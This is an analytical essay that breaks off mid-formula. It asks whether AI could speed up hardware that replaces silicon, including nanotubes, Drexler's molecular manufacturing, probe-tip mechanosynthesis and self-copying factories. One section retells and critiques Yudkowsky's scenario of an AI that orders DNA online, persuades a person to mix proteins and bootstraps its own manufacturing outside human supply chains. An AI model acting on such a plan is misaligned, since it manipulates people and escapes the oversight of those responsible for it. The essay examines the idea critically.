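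AI could speed up some parts of nanotube processor development much more than others. For a chip with a billion logic cells to contain fewer than one metallic tube on average, the sorting that removes these tubes would have to become about 20 million times better than it is now. Sorting is chemistry in liquids, which robots can repeat many times a day. Circuit design can also make most metallic tubes harmless, and AI agents are already good at circuit design. By contrast, studying how the transistors age requires finished devices and months of testing, so AI would speed it up much less. Estimating the speedup for each problem separately would be more useful than using a single figure for all research, and is likely to show that most of the remaining time would go to ageing tests and process tuning.

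### Silicon as a moving target

AI will also improve silicon, so it will help a rival technology catch up only if it speeds up the rival's development more than silicon's. The energy efficiency of AI chips has been doubling about every 2.7 years. At that rate, silicon will improve 13-fold in ten years (2^(10/2.7)), so a rival that takes ten years to develop and is ten times as efficient as today's silicon will arrive slightly behind. If AI doubled the speed of all hardware research, the rival would be ready in five years, but silicon would also improve 13-fold in those five years, and the rival would be behind by the same margin.

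AI may improve silicon chips before it speeds up the development of their replacements. Existing fabs can make a better silicon design straight away, and Forethought expects anyone in a hurry to work first on the improvements that bring results soonest. AI labour would therefore go to software, then to chip designs that need no new factory equipment, and later to new processes. The agents with the best results so far have all been working on designs that suit silicon.

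Some of those gains would also help a rival to silicon. The Berkeley core does 85% more work per clock cycle because of changes to how it organises instructions, and a nanotube version could use the same changes. Improvements in how fabs make silicon transistors are harder to transfer, so they are the gains that would keep a rival behind.

The objection also weakens with time, because silicon can't improve forever. If progress were ten times faster, chips of conventional design would use up their remaining 200-fold gain in energy efficiency in about two years instead of 21. A rival would then have unlimited time to catch up, but to be ten times as efficient as silicon at its best, it would have to be about 2,000 times as efficient as silicon is now. Nanotubes and two-dimensional materials would fall far short of that, because their wires waste as much energy as silicon's do.

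## Molecular manufacturing as a way around the chip factory

Molecular manufacturing would need no fab, unlike the rivals to silicon described so far, most of which would also keep the wires that waste so much of a chip's energy. Its best-known advocate, the engineer Eric Drexler, calculated that it could make computers more than a thousand times as energy-efficient as today's chips. If he is right, silicon could not improve fast enough to stay competitive for long. But chemists and physicists have argued for decades about whether molecular manufacturing is possible.

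### Building by pressing molecules together

In 1981 Drexler argued that once chemists could design proteins, they could use them to make molecular machines that hold reactive molecules in exact positions. He expected better computers to be one result. In his popular 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*, he called these machines assemblers. They would bond atoms "in virtually any stable pattern", according to the history in Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*. Critics took this to mean that an assembler could make anything, but *Nanomedicine, Volume I* points out that Drexler acknowledged in *Engines of Creation* that assemblers could not build some possible structures.

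Drexler made the technical case later, in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and his book *Nanosystems* (1992). It centres on mechanosynthesis, which means forming chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules. In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid collide at random, and their shapes and reactivity determine which atoms bond. In mechanosynthesis, a stiff tool carries a reactive molecule on its tip and presses it against a chosen atom. For example, one tool might pull a hydrogen atom off a diamond surface, leaving a carbon atom with a free bond. A second tool would then press a small group of carbon atoms onto that spot and withdraw. The group stays behind if it is bonded more strongly to the surface than to the tool.

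Heat makes the tool shake, so it could press its load against the wrong atom. For a tool of stiffness s, meaning the sideways force per unit of distance that its tip moves, the typical error is:

σ = √(kT/s)

Drexler designed a robot arm about 100 nanometres long with a stiffness of about 25 newtons per metre. At room temperature, thermal motion shifts the tip's position with a standard deviation σ of 0.013 nanometres, about a twelfth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. The chance that the tip strays by a distance x is roughly e^(−x²/2σ²), which for 0.1 nanometres is about one in ten trillion. An arm with a tenth of the stiffness would stray that far about one time in 20. Drexler therefore wanted short, thick arms made of diamond-like carbon (diamondoid).

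Small machines can also work very fast. If a machine is shrunk to a tenth of its length and its parts still move at the same speed, each stroke is a tenth as long, so the machine makes ten times as many strokes per second. The pieces it handles shrink in proportion, so it processes its own mass in a tenth of the time. Drexler's arm contains about 4 million atoms and would perform about a million operations a second. Even if each operation added only one atom, the arm would handle its own mass in about four seconds.

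A single arm is still useless for making large objects, so Drexler proposed assembly in stages. Tools fixed to moving belts, which he called molecular mills, would each repeat one reaction and turn out small blocks. Robot arms would join the blocks into larger ones, and bigger, slower arms would join those. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote his example of a car made of a thousand pieces, each made of a thousand smaller pieces, and so on down to molecules. Ten levels of assembly would be enough to get from molecules to the finished car.

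His worked example is a desktop factory that weighs about a kilogram and assembles a one-kilogram product in ten stages, taking about an hour. A list of claims at the start of *Nanosystems*, as reproduced by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gives a longer limit of 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours).

The hourly figure is plausible if the arms work as designed. A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so placing them individually within an hour takes 1.4 × 10²² operations per second. That would require 1.4 × 10¹⁶ arms, which would weigh about a gram in total, leaving the other 999 grams for motors, cooling pipes and the larger machines. But the calculation assumes that every reaction works almost every time, that the small organic molecules in the feedstock arrive sorted and uncontaminated, and that someone has already designed the factory and built the first copy.

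### Computers made of sliding rods

Drexler's computer uses sliding rods instead of transistors. Each rod is about a nanometre thick and moves a short way along its length to change a signal from 0 to 1. The rods cross at right angles and have knobs on their sides. At each crossing, a knob on an input rod either blocks the output rod or leaves its path clear. When a drive mechanism pulls on the output rod, the rod moves only if no input blocks it. Engineers can build any digital circuit from such gates.

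According to *Nanosystems*, such a gate would occupy about 10 cubic nanometres, switch in about 0.1 nanoseconds and lose less than 10⁻²¹ joules. This loss can be below the Landauer limit at room temperature because a rod can return most of the energy in its spring and the gate doesn't have to erase information. The whole computer would perform 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt, or use 10⁻¹⁶ joules per instruction.

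NVIDIA's Rubin data centre uses about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules for an operation on 8-bit numbers, or 1,400 times as much. The comparison is rough because an instruction and an 8-bit operation involve different amounts of work. Still, a 1,400-fold advantage would be several times the 200-fold improvement that conventional silicon chips may have left. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* cites a suggestion by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle that nearly reversible operation could cut energy use by another factor of 100.

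Drexler also gives a cooling capacity of 100,000 watts for a cube one centimetre across. Multiplying this by the efficiency gives 10²¹ instructions per second. The 100-megawatt data centre performs 7 × 10²⁰ operations per second at its peak, so the cube would do about as much with a thousandth of the power.

All these numbers are calculated on the assumption that every atom in a rod is in its intended place, that the rods slide about a billion times a second, and that the drag on them comes only from sources that theorists can estimate, mainly collisions with vibrations in the material. Drexler chose mechanical parts because he could analyse them with fair confidence, although he expected molecular electronic devices to be faster. He was trying to establish a minimum level of performance that future engineers could match or exceed. This method is sensible, but the design would not establish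 that minimum if the rods jammed or the surfaces rearranged themselves, because the computer would not work.

### Assemblers, nanofactories and ribosomes

"Molecular manufacturing" can refer to two quite different machines. One is the assembler, a microscopic device that floats in liquid, takes in feedstock and builds copies of itself. *Nanosystems* sketches a minimal version, which Freitas and Merkle describe as having about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, and measuring 100 nanometres across. A larger design in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* contains about a billion atoms and would copy itself in under 15 minutes. One arm placing a million atoms a second would need nearly 17 minutes, so the device must have more than one arm.

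A nanofactory is fixed in place and can be large enough to stand on a desk. None of its machines can copy itself, but together they can make all the parts of another factory. Supporters have mostly preferred this version since a 2004 paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate. It is easier to control because its machines stop working when removed from the factory. The choice matters less for displacing silicon, since either version could make computers without a fab.

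Neither one extends the chip industry's lithography. The best lithography machines print billions of lines at once, each about 8 to 13 nanometres wide, but the edges are ragged and no one controls where each atom goes. Molecular manufacturing would build structures up from molecules instead of carving them out by removing material, as a fab does.

Biology is much closer to Drexler's idea. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, follows instructions and adds about 20 amino acids a second, so it processes its own mass in amino acids in about 20 minutes. Ribosomes prove that molecular machines can build to a programme. But they are flexible, work in water and depend on random motion to bring them parts. They also make only chains of amino acids, which then have to fold. No living thing makes diamond gears or gigahertz logic, and Drexler's proposal depends on reproducing the ribosome's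 abilities with stiff materials in a dry, clean space.

### Fat fingers, friction and unstable surfaces

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule buckyball, attacked the proposal in *Scientific American* in 2001. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) recounts the exchange. Smalley's "fat fingers" objection was that controlling a reaction requires controlling all of the ten or so atoms around it, and there is no room for that many manipulators. His "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom would stick to the manipulator and not come off.

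Drexler replied that mechanosynthesis doesn't use a finger for every atom, because the surrounding structure already holds most of the atoms in place and the tool needs only a few atoms at its tip. He answered the "sticky fingers" objection by citing experiments in which a microscope's tip had moved an atom and released it. The debate continued in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, where Smalley conceded that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry but argued that they need water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to use. Smalley also doubted that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the desired reaction.

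Rintamaki thinks Drexler won the debate with Smalley. He did win on Smalley's original objections, because they claimed that something was impossible, and one working example is enough to refute that. Smalley's later doubt is harder to dismiss. Pressing two molecules together with a tool will cause some reactions but not others, and a factory needs a complete set of reactions that work. Only calculation and experiment, one reaction at a time, can establish whether such a set exists for diamond.

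The physicist Richard Jones, who wrote *Soft Machines* (2004), raised objections that have lasted better. He asked whether the parts would keep their shape. An atom at the surface of a crystal has fewer neighbours than one inside, so the surfaces of tiny pieces of bare diamond tend to rearrange into something more like graphite. Drexler's designs cap the surface with hydrogen, which works for the smallest pieces, since petroleum contains stable hydrogen-capped cages of diamond-like carbon. But no one has made the strained rings and toothed wheels that his bearings and gears require.

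Jones also worried about friction and heat, because small parts have a very large surface area for their volume. Drexler calculated that drag would be proportional to speed. If so, and if drag were ten times larger than he estimated, running the rods at a tenth of the speed would bring the energy loss per stroke back to his original figure. But surfaces can also catch on each other, build up strain and snap free, losing about the same energy each time however slowly they move. Carbon sheets and nested nanotubes can slide with almost none of this friction, but whether diamond-like parts with knobs and corners can do the same hasn't been tested.

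An error in the friction estimate would matter because the machinery is so dense. At the efficiency *Nanomedicine* gives, a solid block of rod logic would produce a million watts of heat per cubic centimetre. Drexler's cooling system could remove a tenth of that, so logic could fill at most a tenth of the space. With ten times the friction at the same speed, it could fill at most a hundredth.

Jones's third concern is shaking, and here Drexler has the stronger argument, at least on paper. Rintamaki notes that *Nanosystems* treats positional errors at length. In a later restatement in Nanowerk (2013), Drexler calls for energy barriers of more than 50 kT against unwanted movements, which is close to the 55 kT that a chip like the H100 needs to keep its bits reliable.

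Two scientific academies also reviewed the proposal. The American one found no specific mistake in Drexler's calculations, but said that no one could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such factories, and recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence for such machines in peer-reviewed work. Open Philanthropy reviewed both reports and noted that the British one had only two pages on the subject, and that its criticism seemed aimed more at the free-floating assembler than at the factory. Open Philanthropy knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation of the proposal.

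### What probe tips have done

The closest thing to a mechanosynthesis tool is a scanning probe microscope, which moves a needle across a surface, less than a nanometre above it. One type measures a small electric current between the needle and the surface, and another measures the force between them. In 1990 Don Eigler and a colleague at IBM reported that they had used the current-measuring type to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface cooled to 4 kelvin. Xenon hardly bonds to anything, so the needle could drag the atoms without breaking chemical bonds.

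A Japanese group went further in 2003, using only mechanical force to remove a silicon atom from a silicon surface at 78 kelvin and later to put one back. This was mechanosynthesis, since it broke and made strong bonds, and Rintamaki considers it one of the field's most important results. But the group worked within the top layer of a crystal, where the neighbouring atoms leave a gap of the right shape, and did not build anything above that layer.

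Several laboratories now use hydrogen-removal lithography. They cover a silicon surface with hydrogen, one atom for each silicon atom, and use current from the needle to knock off chosen hydrogens. They then let in a gas whose molecules can attach only at the bare spots. A team at the University of New South Wales used this method in 2012 to make a transistor from a single phosphorus atom. In 2024 a group at University College London reported placing single arsenic atoms in silicon within four lattice positions of the target, with a 97% success rate.

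This is the most practical technique so far for placing single atoms in electronic devices. It also depends heavily on the chip industry, because it starts with a silicon wafer and the finished device needs ordinary metal contacts. The needle only removes atoms, and a reaction with a gas adds new ones, so the technique makes patterns in a layer rather than free-standing parts. In its present form, it would add a step to silicon manufacturing.

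Work on diamond is much less advanced. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle described a set of nine tools that, according to quantum-mechanical calculations, should be enough to build diamond and make more of the same tools. Rintamaki found no published experiment that directly followed this up. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, won public money that year to test such reactions, and his group did careful work, but mostly on silicon. In 2023 titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, reviewed the literature on diamond mechanosynthesis and found that nobody had yet demonstrated the basic step, using a tip to add carbon at a chosen place on diamond, in an experiment. titotal concluded that very little public research was under way, and that AI would have to do experiments as well as calculations, because accurate quantum calculations quickly become too large as the number of atoms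 rises.

One persistent difficulty is that researchers don't know exactly how the atoms at the end of their needle are arranged, and the arrangement can change whenever the needle touches something. In 2025 a team at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies reported fixing specially made molecules to a silicon surface and using them to image the needle's end, which revealed its structure. The same molecules then reproducibly pulled hydrogen atoms off the needle. However, this reaction removes an atom, and a factory would also have to add carbon, thousands of times in a row.

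Drexler, a supporter of molecular manufacturing, told Open Philanthropy that disagreement about feasibility was holding up the work. Jones, a critic, replied that progress was slow mainly because the science is difficult. Funding has been short, so the small number of results is weak evidence that the goal is impossible. It is better evidence that the first factory will take time to build, since the work must begin with experiments that no one has yet done.

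### The atoms in a gram

By most accounts the IBM team needed about 22 hours to place its 35 atoms, or about 38 minutes per atom. Later equipment is faster, and Phoenix (2005) estimated in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* that an automated probe microscope might perform ten operations a second. If each operation placed one atom, one such microscope would still need about 160 trillion years to assemble a gram of carbon, which contains 5 × 10²² atoms.

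A gram is a lot of material for a computer, so the table also gives the time to build the equivalent of one H100's logic. The H100's 80 billion transistors correspond to about 20 billion simple gates at four transistors each. One of Drexler's gates occupies 10 cubic nanometres and would contain about 1,760 atoms if it were solid diamond, so 20 billion gates would contain about 3.5 × 10¹³ atoms.

| Speed of one tool | One gate | Logic of an H100 | One gram |
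|---|---|---|---|
| 35 atoms in 22 hours (IBM, 1990) | 46 days | 2.5 billion years | 4 × 10¹⁸ years |
| 10 atoms a second (Phoenix's estimate) | 3 minutes | 110,000 years | 160 trillion years |
| A million atoms a second (Drexler's design) | 2 milliseconds | 13 months | 1.6 billion years |

The last entry is consistent with *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, which gives more than a billion years for a gram at the same speed. Making a gram in an hour would take 14 trillion of Drexler's arms, or 1.4 billion billion of today's microscopes at ten atoms a second each. Faster needles cannot close a gap of that size, so someone has to make enormous numbers of tools, which in practice means using tools to build more tools.

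But a single gate, in the first column, would take under two months even at IBM's 1990 speed, so slow tools would not prevent a first demonstration. Errors are a much greater obstacle. If each placement succeeds 97% of the time, like the arsenic atoms, the chance of getting all 1,760 right is about 5 × 10⁻²⁴. An even chance of a perfect gate requires an error rate of no more than about one in 2,500 placements. For the minimal assembler of 20 million atoms, Freitas and Merkle give a tolerable error rate of one in 100 million, which would leave about 82% of the devices free of errors. Builders who could see and undo mistakes would need less accuracy, but they would have to pause to check for them.

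### Yudkowsky's route through proteins

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who argued with Cannell about the limits of hardware, starts from biology instead of microscopes. In a 2008 essay, he imagined an AI that learns to predict how proteins fold. The AI designs proteins for specific jobs, orders the matching DNA online from commercial laboratories, and persuades someone to mix the products. The proteins assemble themselves into a crude machine that, like a ribosome, takes instructions from outside. That machine builds a better one, and so on until the AI has full molecular manufacturing. He thought this might take about a week.

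Yudkowsky presents this as a minimum, since a superintelligence might find a better way. He is confident in the end point because covalent bonds would hold a machine together far more strongly than the weak forces that hold a folded protein in shape. He expects such machines to surpass bacteria as aeroplanes surpass birds. If he is right, an AI could make its own computing hardware without lithography machines, pure silicon or a fab, and would need almost nothing else from the existing economy.

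In a forum debate, one critic pointed out that this last claim is the one people want evidence for. The AI would have to make something comparable to a fab's products without a giant supply chain or many slow, expensive experiments. It would also have to avoid being held up by the steps no one can speed up, which normally come to dominate the total time. Another participant, replying to Yudkowsky directly, thought he was leaving out many intermediate steps and the large amount of laboratory work they would take. This participant believed that scattered papers from different laboratories with different equipment do not contain enough information for even a superintelligence to simulate the nanoscale and skip the research.

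Part of the story has come true since 2008. AlphaFold, an AI program from Google DeepMind, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, and David Baker of the University of Washington shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins. His group has designed new enzymes and made protein rings that fit around protein axles, although the rings have no motor and only jiggle between positions. In 2023 the group reported that about 19% of the tested proteins from its design program RFdiffusion bound to their targets.

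A 19% success rate is good enough for parts that chemists can test separately. If a machine needs ten such parts and the AI orders 20 versions of each, each part has a 98.5% chance (1 − 0.81²⁰) of at least one success, and the chance of getting all ten is 86%. One order of 200 proteins would probably be enough. But binding to a target is simple compared with holding a reactive molecule in place and pressing it onto a workpiece, and parts that work separately can still fail when combined.

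The one-week estimate leaves almost no time for such failures. Yudkowsky mentioned laboratories that could deliver in 72 hours, which allows two rounds of orders in a week. The AI would have to design a new kind of machine, at several successive levels, and be right nearly every time. If there were four levels and each took 20 two-week rounds, the work would take about three years. That is far longer than a week but still much faster than developing a transistor, because a round of protein experiments takes days or weeks while a test wafer takes months.

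The hardest transition is from wet machines to dry ones. The tools that would build diamond have free chemical bonds at their tips and would react with water immediately, so a machine that works in water would have to build a sealed, dry chamber and operate inside it. *Nanosystems* makes this transition a separate stage between machines that work in solution and machines that make diamondoid. Jones, who otherwise prefers the biological route over the microscope-based one, told Open Philanthropy that he doubted soft machines could lead to hard ones, and no work in protein design so far has shown that they can.

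An AI could also avoid the transition by computing with soft machinery. This is possible in principle, since brains grow from common elements without a factory and do a great deal of computing. Molecular circuits designed by people are far less capable. In 2011, researchers at the California Institute of Technology built a DNA circuit that took hours to calculate the square root of a four-bit number. A brain-like organ also could not directly replace a chip, because it could not run the same software.

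DNA can, however, help arrange better materials. In DNA origami, chemists fold long strands of DNA into chosen shapes. A group in Munich has used this method to make a robot arm 25 nanometres long that turns when an electric field pulls on it. In 2020 a team at Peking University used DNA structures with trenches in them to line up carbon nanotubes about 10 nanometres apart, with over 95% in place, which addresses a known difficulty with nanotube transistors. The team still needed lithography to connect the tubes, so the method seems more likely to improve a fab's products than to make fabs unnecessary.

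Another debater argued that if a galaxy full of superintelligences could invent molecular manufacturing, a million of them on Earth probably could too. The opponent replied that Earth has limited computing power and few suitable laboratories, and that building more laboratories could take over a year. They disagreed about how many experiments the work would require, and neither had an estimate. Cannell's objection that nanotechnology could not be fundamentally more energy-efficient than biology is less important here, because hardware that built itself from common materials could displace silicon even if it used as much energy as a present-day chip.

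### From a probe tip to a computing device

Rintamaki divides the path to molecular manufacturing into five milestones: mechanosynthesis of any kind, a three-dimensional structure, an electric motor, an assembler, and an object large enough to see. A computing device could come before the last two, because a few gates would be enough to show that the idea works. The table lists the requirements for making such a device by the microscope route, and then for making useful numbers of them.

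| Step | Published results so far | Where AI design could save time |
|---|---|---|
| Tips that add carbon reliably and can be reloaded | Silicon atoms swapped, hydrogen removed, no carbon added to diamond | Choosing reactions, designing tip molecules, recognising damaged tips |
| A solid part of a thousand or more atoms | None | Planning the order of placement, spotting errors |
| A rod that slides in a sleeve | None | Designing surfaces that slide easily |
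| Gates connected to each other and to ordinary electronics | None | Most of the logic design and some of the interface |
| Tools that build more tools | None | Factory layout, control software, simpler designs |

AI would help most with choosing what to try. The nine-tool set of 2008 required many quantum-mechanical calculations, which AI models can now approximate thousands of times faster. AI can also run the microscopes. Programs already recognise when a needle has gone blunt and repair it without help, and in 2022 researchers in Finland trained one to move silver atoms into a pattern. Running hundreds of microscopes automatically, day and night, could shorten the first step from decades to years.

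AI would save less time on measuring friction in a real sleeve or testing how long a rod lasts, because someone has to make the parts first. A simulation can predict drag only from the mechanisms its programmers included. The builders will also have to run the machine to learn how often contamination ruins a reactive tip, since one stray water molecule could do so.

The last step poses a circular problem. Semiconductor Digest's *Making sense of the molecular machine shop* reports the view that only a nanofactory can build a nanofactory, so something else must make the first one. *Nanomedicine* predicts that the first simple assembler will be a large machine, probably a modified probe microscope with several heads. At ten atoms a second, one head would take 23 days to place the 20 million atoms of the minimal assembler, which is quite practical if the error rate is low enough. The large first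 machine therefore depends on the same reliable chemistry as the first gate.

Very small amounts of the product could be valuable, which would help to pay for the early steps. Foresight Institute's *The spiral of capability* predicts that the first molecular electronics will be worth billions of dollars a gram. That is low for an AI chip. The diamond in enough gates for an H100 would weigh 0.7 billionths of a gram, so at the chip's price of $30,000 it would be worth about $40 trillion a gram. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that a new device has no customers while it is expensive and performs poorly. Molecular logic could be commercially viable at an extremely high price per gram, but the first gates would still have to work in circuits that somebody wants.

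Expert forecasts for molecular manufacturing vary by decades. In the 1990s, MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* estimated that its products were probably a few decades away. Around 2015, Drexler and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that a version able to change society might take less than ten years, given plenty of money and agreement on how to proceed. The three other scientists Open Philanthropy interviewed expected a longer wait. Those conditions were never met, so the ten-year forecast remains untested. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* gives no firm figure for getting from the first fabricator to a full factory, because no one can know in advance how much debugging and redesign the machines will need.

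## How fast production of new hardware could grow

The third premise of the argument for fast displacement is that production can also grow quickly once a better chip works on a pilot line or a molecular machine can copy itself. For chips made in fabs, the pace depends on fab builders, toolmakers and their suppliers. Robots could speed up all of their work, and hardware that builds its own factories might not need these companies.

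### Chip supply in 2025 and 2026

A new fab takes about two to four years to build and start up. TSMC began work on its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. In a 2021 study, John VerWey of Georgetown University found that fabs begun in the previous decade averaged about 640 days from the start of construction to production in Taiwan, 675 in China and 920 in the United States. In March 2025 TSMC budgeted $165 billion for six Arizona fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, or roughly $20 billion per plant.

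Memory is the clearest case of demand growing faster than this pace. SK Hynix leads the market for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that AI processors use. In July 2026 its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, predicted that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history (Yang and Li, *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027*, 2026). In August he forecast that the shortage would last through the end of 2030 (The Korea Times, *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029*, 2026). The chairman of SK Hynix's parent group said in March that adding wafer capacity takes at least four to five years (Digital Watch, *Memory chip shortage could last until 2030, SK chairman warns*, 2026).

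These forecasts come from companies that sell memory, which can charge more when customers expect a shortage. The bank UBS predicts only that the shortage will last until at least the second quarter of 2028. But construction schedules support the claim that new supply is slow to arrive. South Korea's government plans to double the country's memory capacity within five years, or about 15% growth a year.

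SK Hynix's new plant in Indiana will package memory chips, not make wafers, so it is simpler than a fab. The American government finalised grants for it in December 2024. The company broke ground in August 2026, according to The Investor, and expects to start using the cleanroom in late 2028. It expects to reach volume production in the third quarter of 2029, about three years after groundbreaking and nearly five after the grants were finalised.

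Production of AI processors has grown much faster. Nvidia's revenue rose 65% in the year to January 2026, and in August the company forecast a 70% rise for its next fiscal year, a rate that would double revenue in about 16 months. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months.

Capacity grew this fast without a matching growth in fabs because each new chip did more work and because chipmakers gave AI processors wafers that would once have gone to other products. Production of a new device could grow in the same way for a while, but only if it runs on existing production lines rather than needing its own machines.

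EUV lithography machines are scarce. ASML, the only company that makes them, sold 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025. If each machine makes 2,000 exposures a day and a wafer needs 20 of them, one machine can handle about 3,000 wafers a month. TSMC's target of 165,000 wafers a month at 3nm would need 55 machines, more than ASML sold in either year.

### The arithmetic of doubling

If production doubles every T years, the time to reach a target is:

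time = T × log₂(target ÷ starting level)

A pilot plant that makes 1% of the needed output has to grow 100-fold, which takes log₂ 100 = 6.6 doublings. One kilogram of self-copying machinery has to grow a billionfold to reach a million tonnes, which takes about 30 doublings.

| Doubling time | From 1% of the needed output to all of it | From one kilogram to a million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 13 years | 60 years |
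| One year | 6.6 years | 30 years |
| One week | 6.6 weeks | 30 weeks |
| One hour | 6.6 hours | 30 hours |

The time needed to reach a given output depends much less on the starting size than on the doubling time. A pilot plant ten times as large saves only 3.3 doublings, while halving the doubling time halves the entire time needed.

Steady doubling is a good model for an industry that has to use its own output to grow. A fab doesn't make fabs, so its owner doesn't have to expand this way. With enough money, a company could order 99 copies of its pilot plant at once and have them all running in about three years, if builders and toolmakers could fill 99 orders together. Otherwise, the new industry would grow only as fast as those suppliers did.

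A nanofactory, if one can be built, would follow the doubling rule closely. Drexler's desktop design would make its own mass in about an hour, so it could in principle go from a kilogram to a million tonnes in 30 hours. But in the last of those hours the factories would need to produce 500,000 tonnes, about ten times the rate at which the world makes plastic. If each kilogram took 30 megajoules to make, roughly the figure for polyethylene, they would draw 4 terawatts, more than the world's average electricity output. An energy-rich feedstock could supply some of that energy, but someone would first have to produce and deliver it. With a doubling time of one week, the last doubling would need 25 gigawatts, the output of about 25 large power stations.

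Displacing silicon would take far less than a million tonnes of molecular logic, because a gram of Drexler's gates would match the logic of more than a billion H100s. Power supplies, cooling and external connections would weigh far more than the gates. But starting from a kilogram leaves out the time needed to make that kilogram. An assembler of a billion atoms weighs 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms and would need about 55 doublings to reach a kilogram, which would take 14 hours at 15 minutes per doubling.

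### Forethought's industrial explosion

An economy in which robots do the building is an intermediate case between today's fabs and the nanofactory. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, outlines three stages in which production could speed up once AI can direct or perform physical work.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise each of them and reorganise whole factories. Forethought estimates that this would raise physical output about tenfold. It multiplies a factor of two for better work, three for better-run firms and two for office workers who move to manual jobs, then rounds the result. The gain happens only once, because people can work only so efficiently. The last factor also assumes that a very large number of office workers would take factory jobs.

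The second stage begins when robots can do all the physical work, including making more robots. A network of factories can build them together, so no single robot has to copy itself. In the third stage the machines shrink, eventually to molecular scale, because smaller machines can process their own mass of material faster.

Forethought estimates the first doubling time of the second stage in two ways. One divides the value of factories and equipment by what they produce in a year. American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note prints these as billions, and prints the formula upside down.)

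5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Forethought thinks that round-the-clock operation and better management by AI could then cut the time by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less.

The other method is to estimate how long a robot would take to earn back its price. A robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six labourers paid $40,000 a year each would take five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years, because the robots would need new factories and rushed construction is expensive. It then shortens the estimate, because AI would replace the paid design and management work included in a robot's price, and again arrives at about a year.

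The first method is weak because much of American manufacturing makes food, medicines and other things that can't serve as factory equipment. It also leaves out the capital of the mines and power stations that factories depend on. The second method values robots at a human wage, which reflects a shortage of workers that the robots would end. The payback in dollars is therefore a poor guide to how fast robots could physically multiply.

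The note's main text suggests a first doubling time of about a year, but its appendix concludes that "a few years" is likely. According to the appendix, production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years when demand was strong. Two years is the safer figure for the first doubling because it comes from real products and supply chains.

### Growth that speeds up

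Forethought expects doublings to become faster as robots become cheaper to make. In many industries, the cost of a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, a pattern called an experience curve. In the estimates Forethought collects, halving the cost takes between 1 and 2.5 doublings in hardware industries, between 2 and 10 in energy, and about 3 in the economy as a whole. Forethought expects it to take between 1 and 5 for robots. A robot that costs half as much takes half the effort to copy, so the doubling time also halves.

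If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and so on. Growth from 1% to 100% then takes 4.7 years, compared with 6.6 years at a constant one-year doubling time. Thirty doublings take six years instead of 30.

The same rule would fit an infinite number of doublings into six years, so it must fail at some point. It fails badly in Forethought's own extrapolation, in which humanoid robots multiply a billionfold, from 100,000 to 100 trillion, the number Forethought estimates 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power. The doubling time falls from a year to a few days with the slowest learning rate and to a few hours with the middle rate. With the fastest rate, it falls by nine orders of magnitude, to less than a second.

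A one-year doubling time divided by a billion is 0.03 seconds, in which a dropped object falls only half a centimetre. Experience curves describe prices over the range measured, and don't account for the time it takes to melt metal or move a part across a room. They are reasonable evidence that the second or third doubling would be faster than the first, but very weak evidence about the speed of the twentieth.

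### Fruit flies and rats

Forethought bases its top speed on animals rather than on that extrapolation, because an animal with a brain is a machine that can copy itself and respond to what it senses. In warm conditions, a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could therefore become 202 in eight days, a doubling time of a little over a day. Populations of rats, which are stronger and cleverer, can double in about six weeks. Forethought concludes that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks.

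The comparison proves that complicated, self-copying machines can double this quickly, but not that useful ones can. Laboratory flies eat sugar and yeast that somebody else has produced, whereas an industry has to make its own inputs as it grows. Nobody can program a fly as they would a computer, as Forethought acknowledges. The most relevant difference for computing is that a fly consists of soft materials that assemble themselves in water at room temperature. Chip production needs furnaces, vacuum chambers and extremely pure crystals, none of which assembles itself this way.

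Forethought calls days or weeks an upper bound on speed, but that bound could also be too slow. The biological evidence that this speed is possible doesn't show that it is the maximum. Evolution didn't select for the fastest possible factory, so engineers might beat it.

Small size may be the part of the comparison that carries over best. In a comment on Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), an engineer described his design for a machine shop that copies itself. At full size, it would double in about a year. Running it day and night and using shorter-lived equipment would help, but the largest gain would come from building everything at a fifth of the normal size, which would bring the doubling time down to about five weeks. He noted that ovens and electric motors don't benefit from shrinking in the same way.

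### Binder's accounts of the whole economy

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the foundation Coefficient Giving, addresses the main gap in Forethought's first method. His series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, counts the mines, power stations and machine shops behind each factory, using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other.

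The calculation looks for the fastest rate at which every industry can grow together. Let x be the list of all industries' yearly outputs. Three tables, A, D and B, give what each industry uses up, what it needs to replace worn-out equipment, and how much equipment it must own, all per dollar of output. If nothing goes to consumers, output has to cover those needs:
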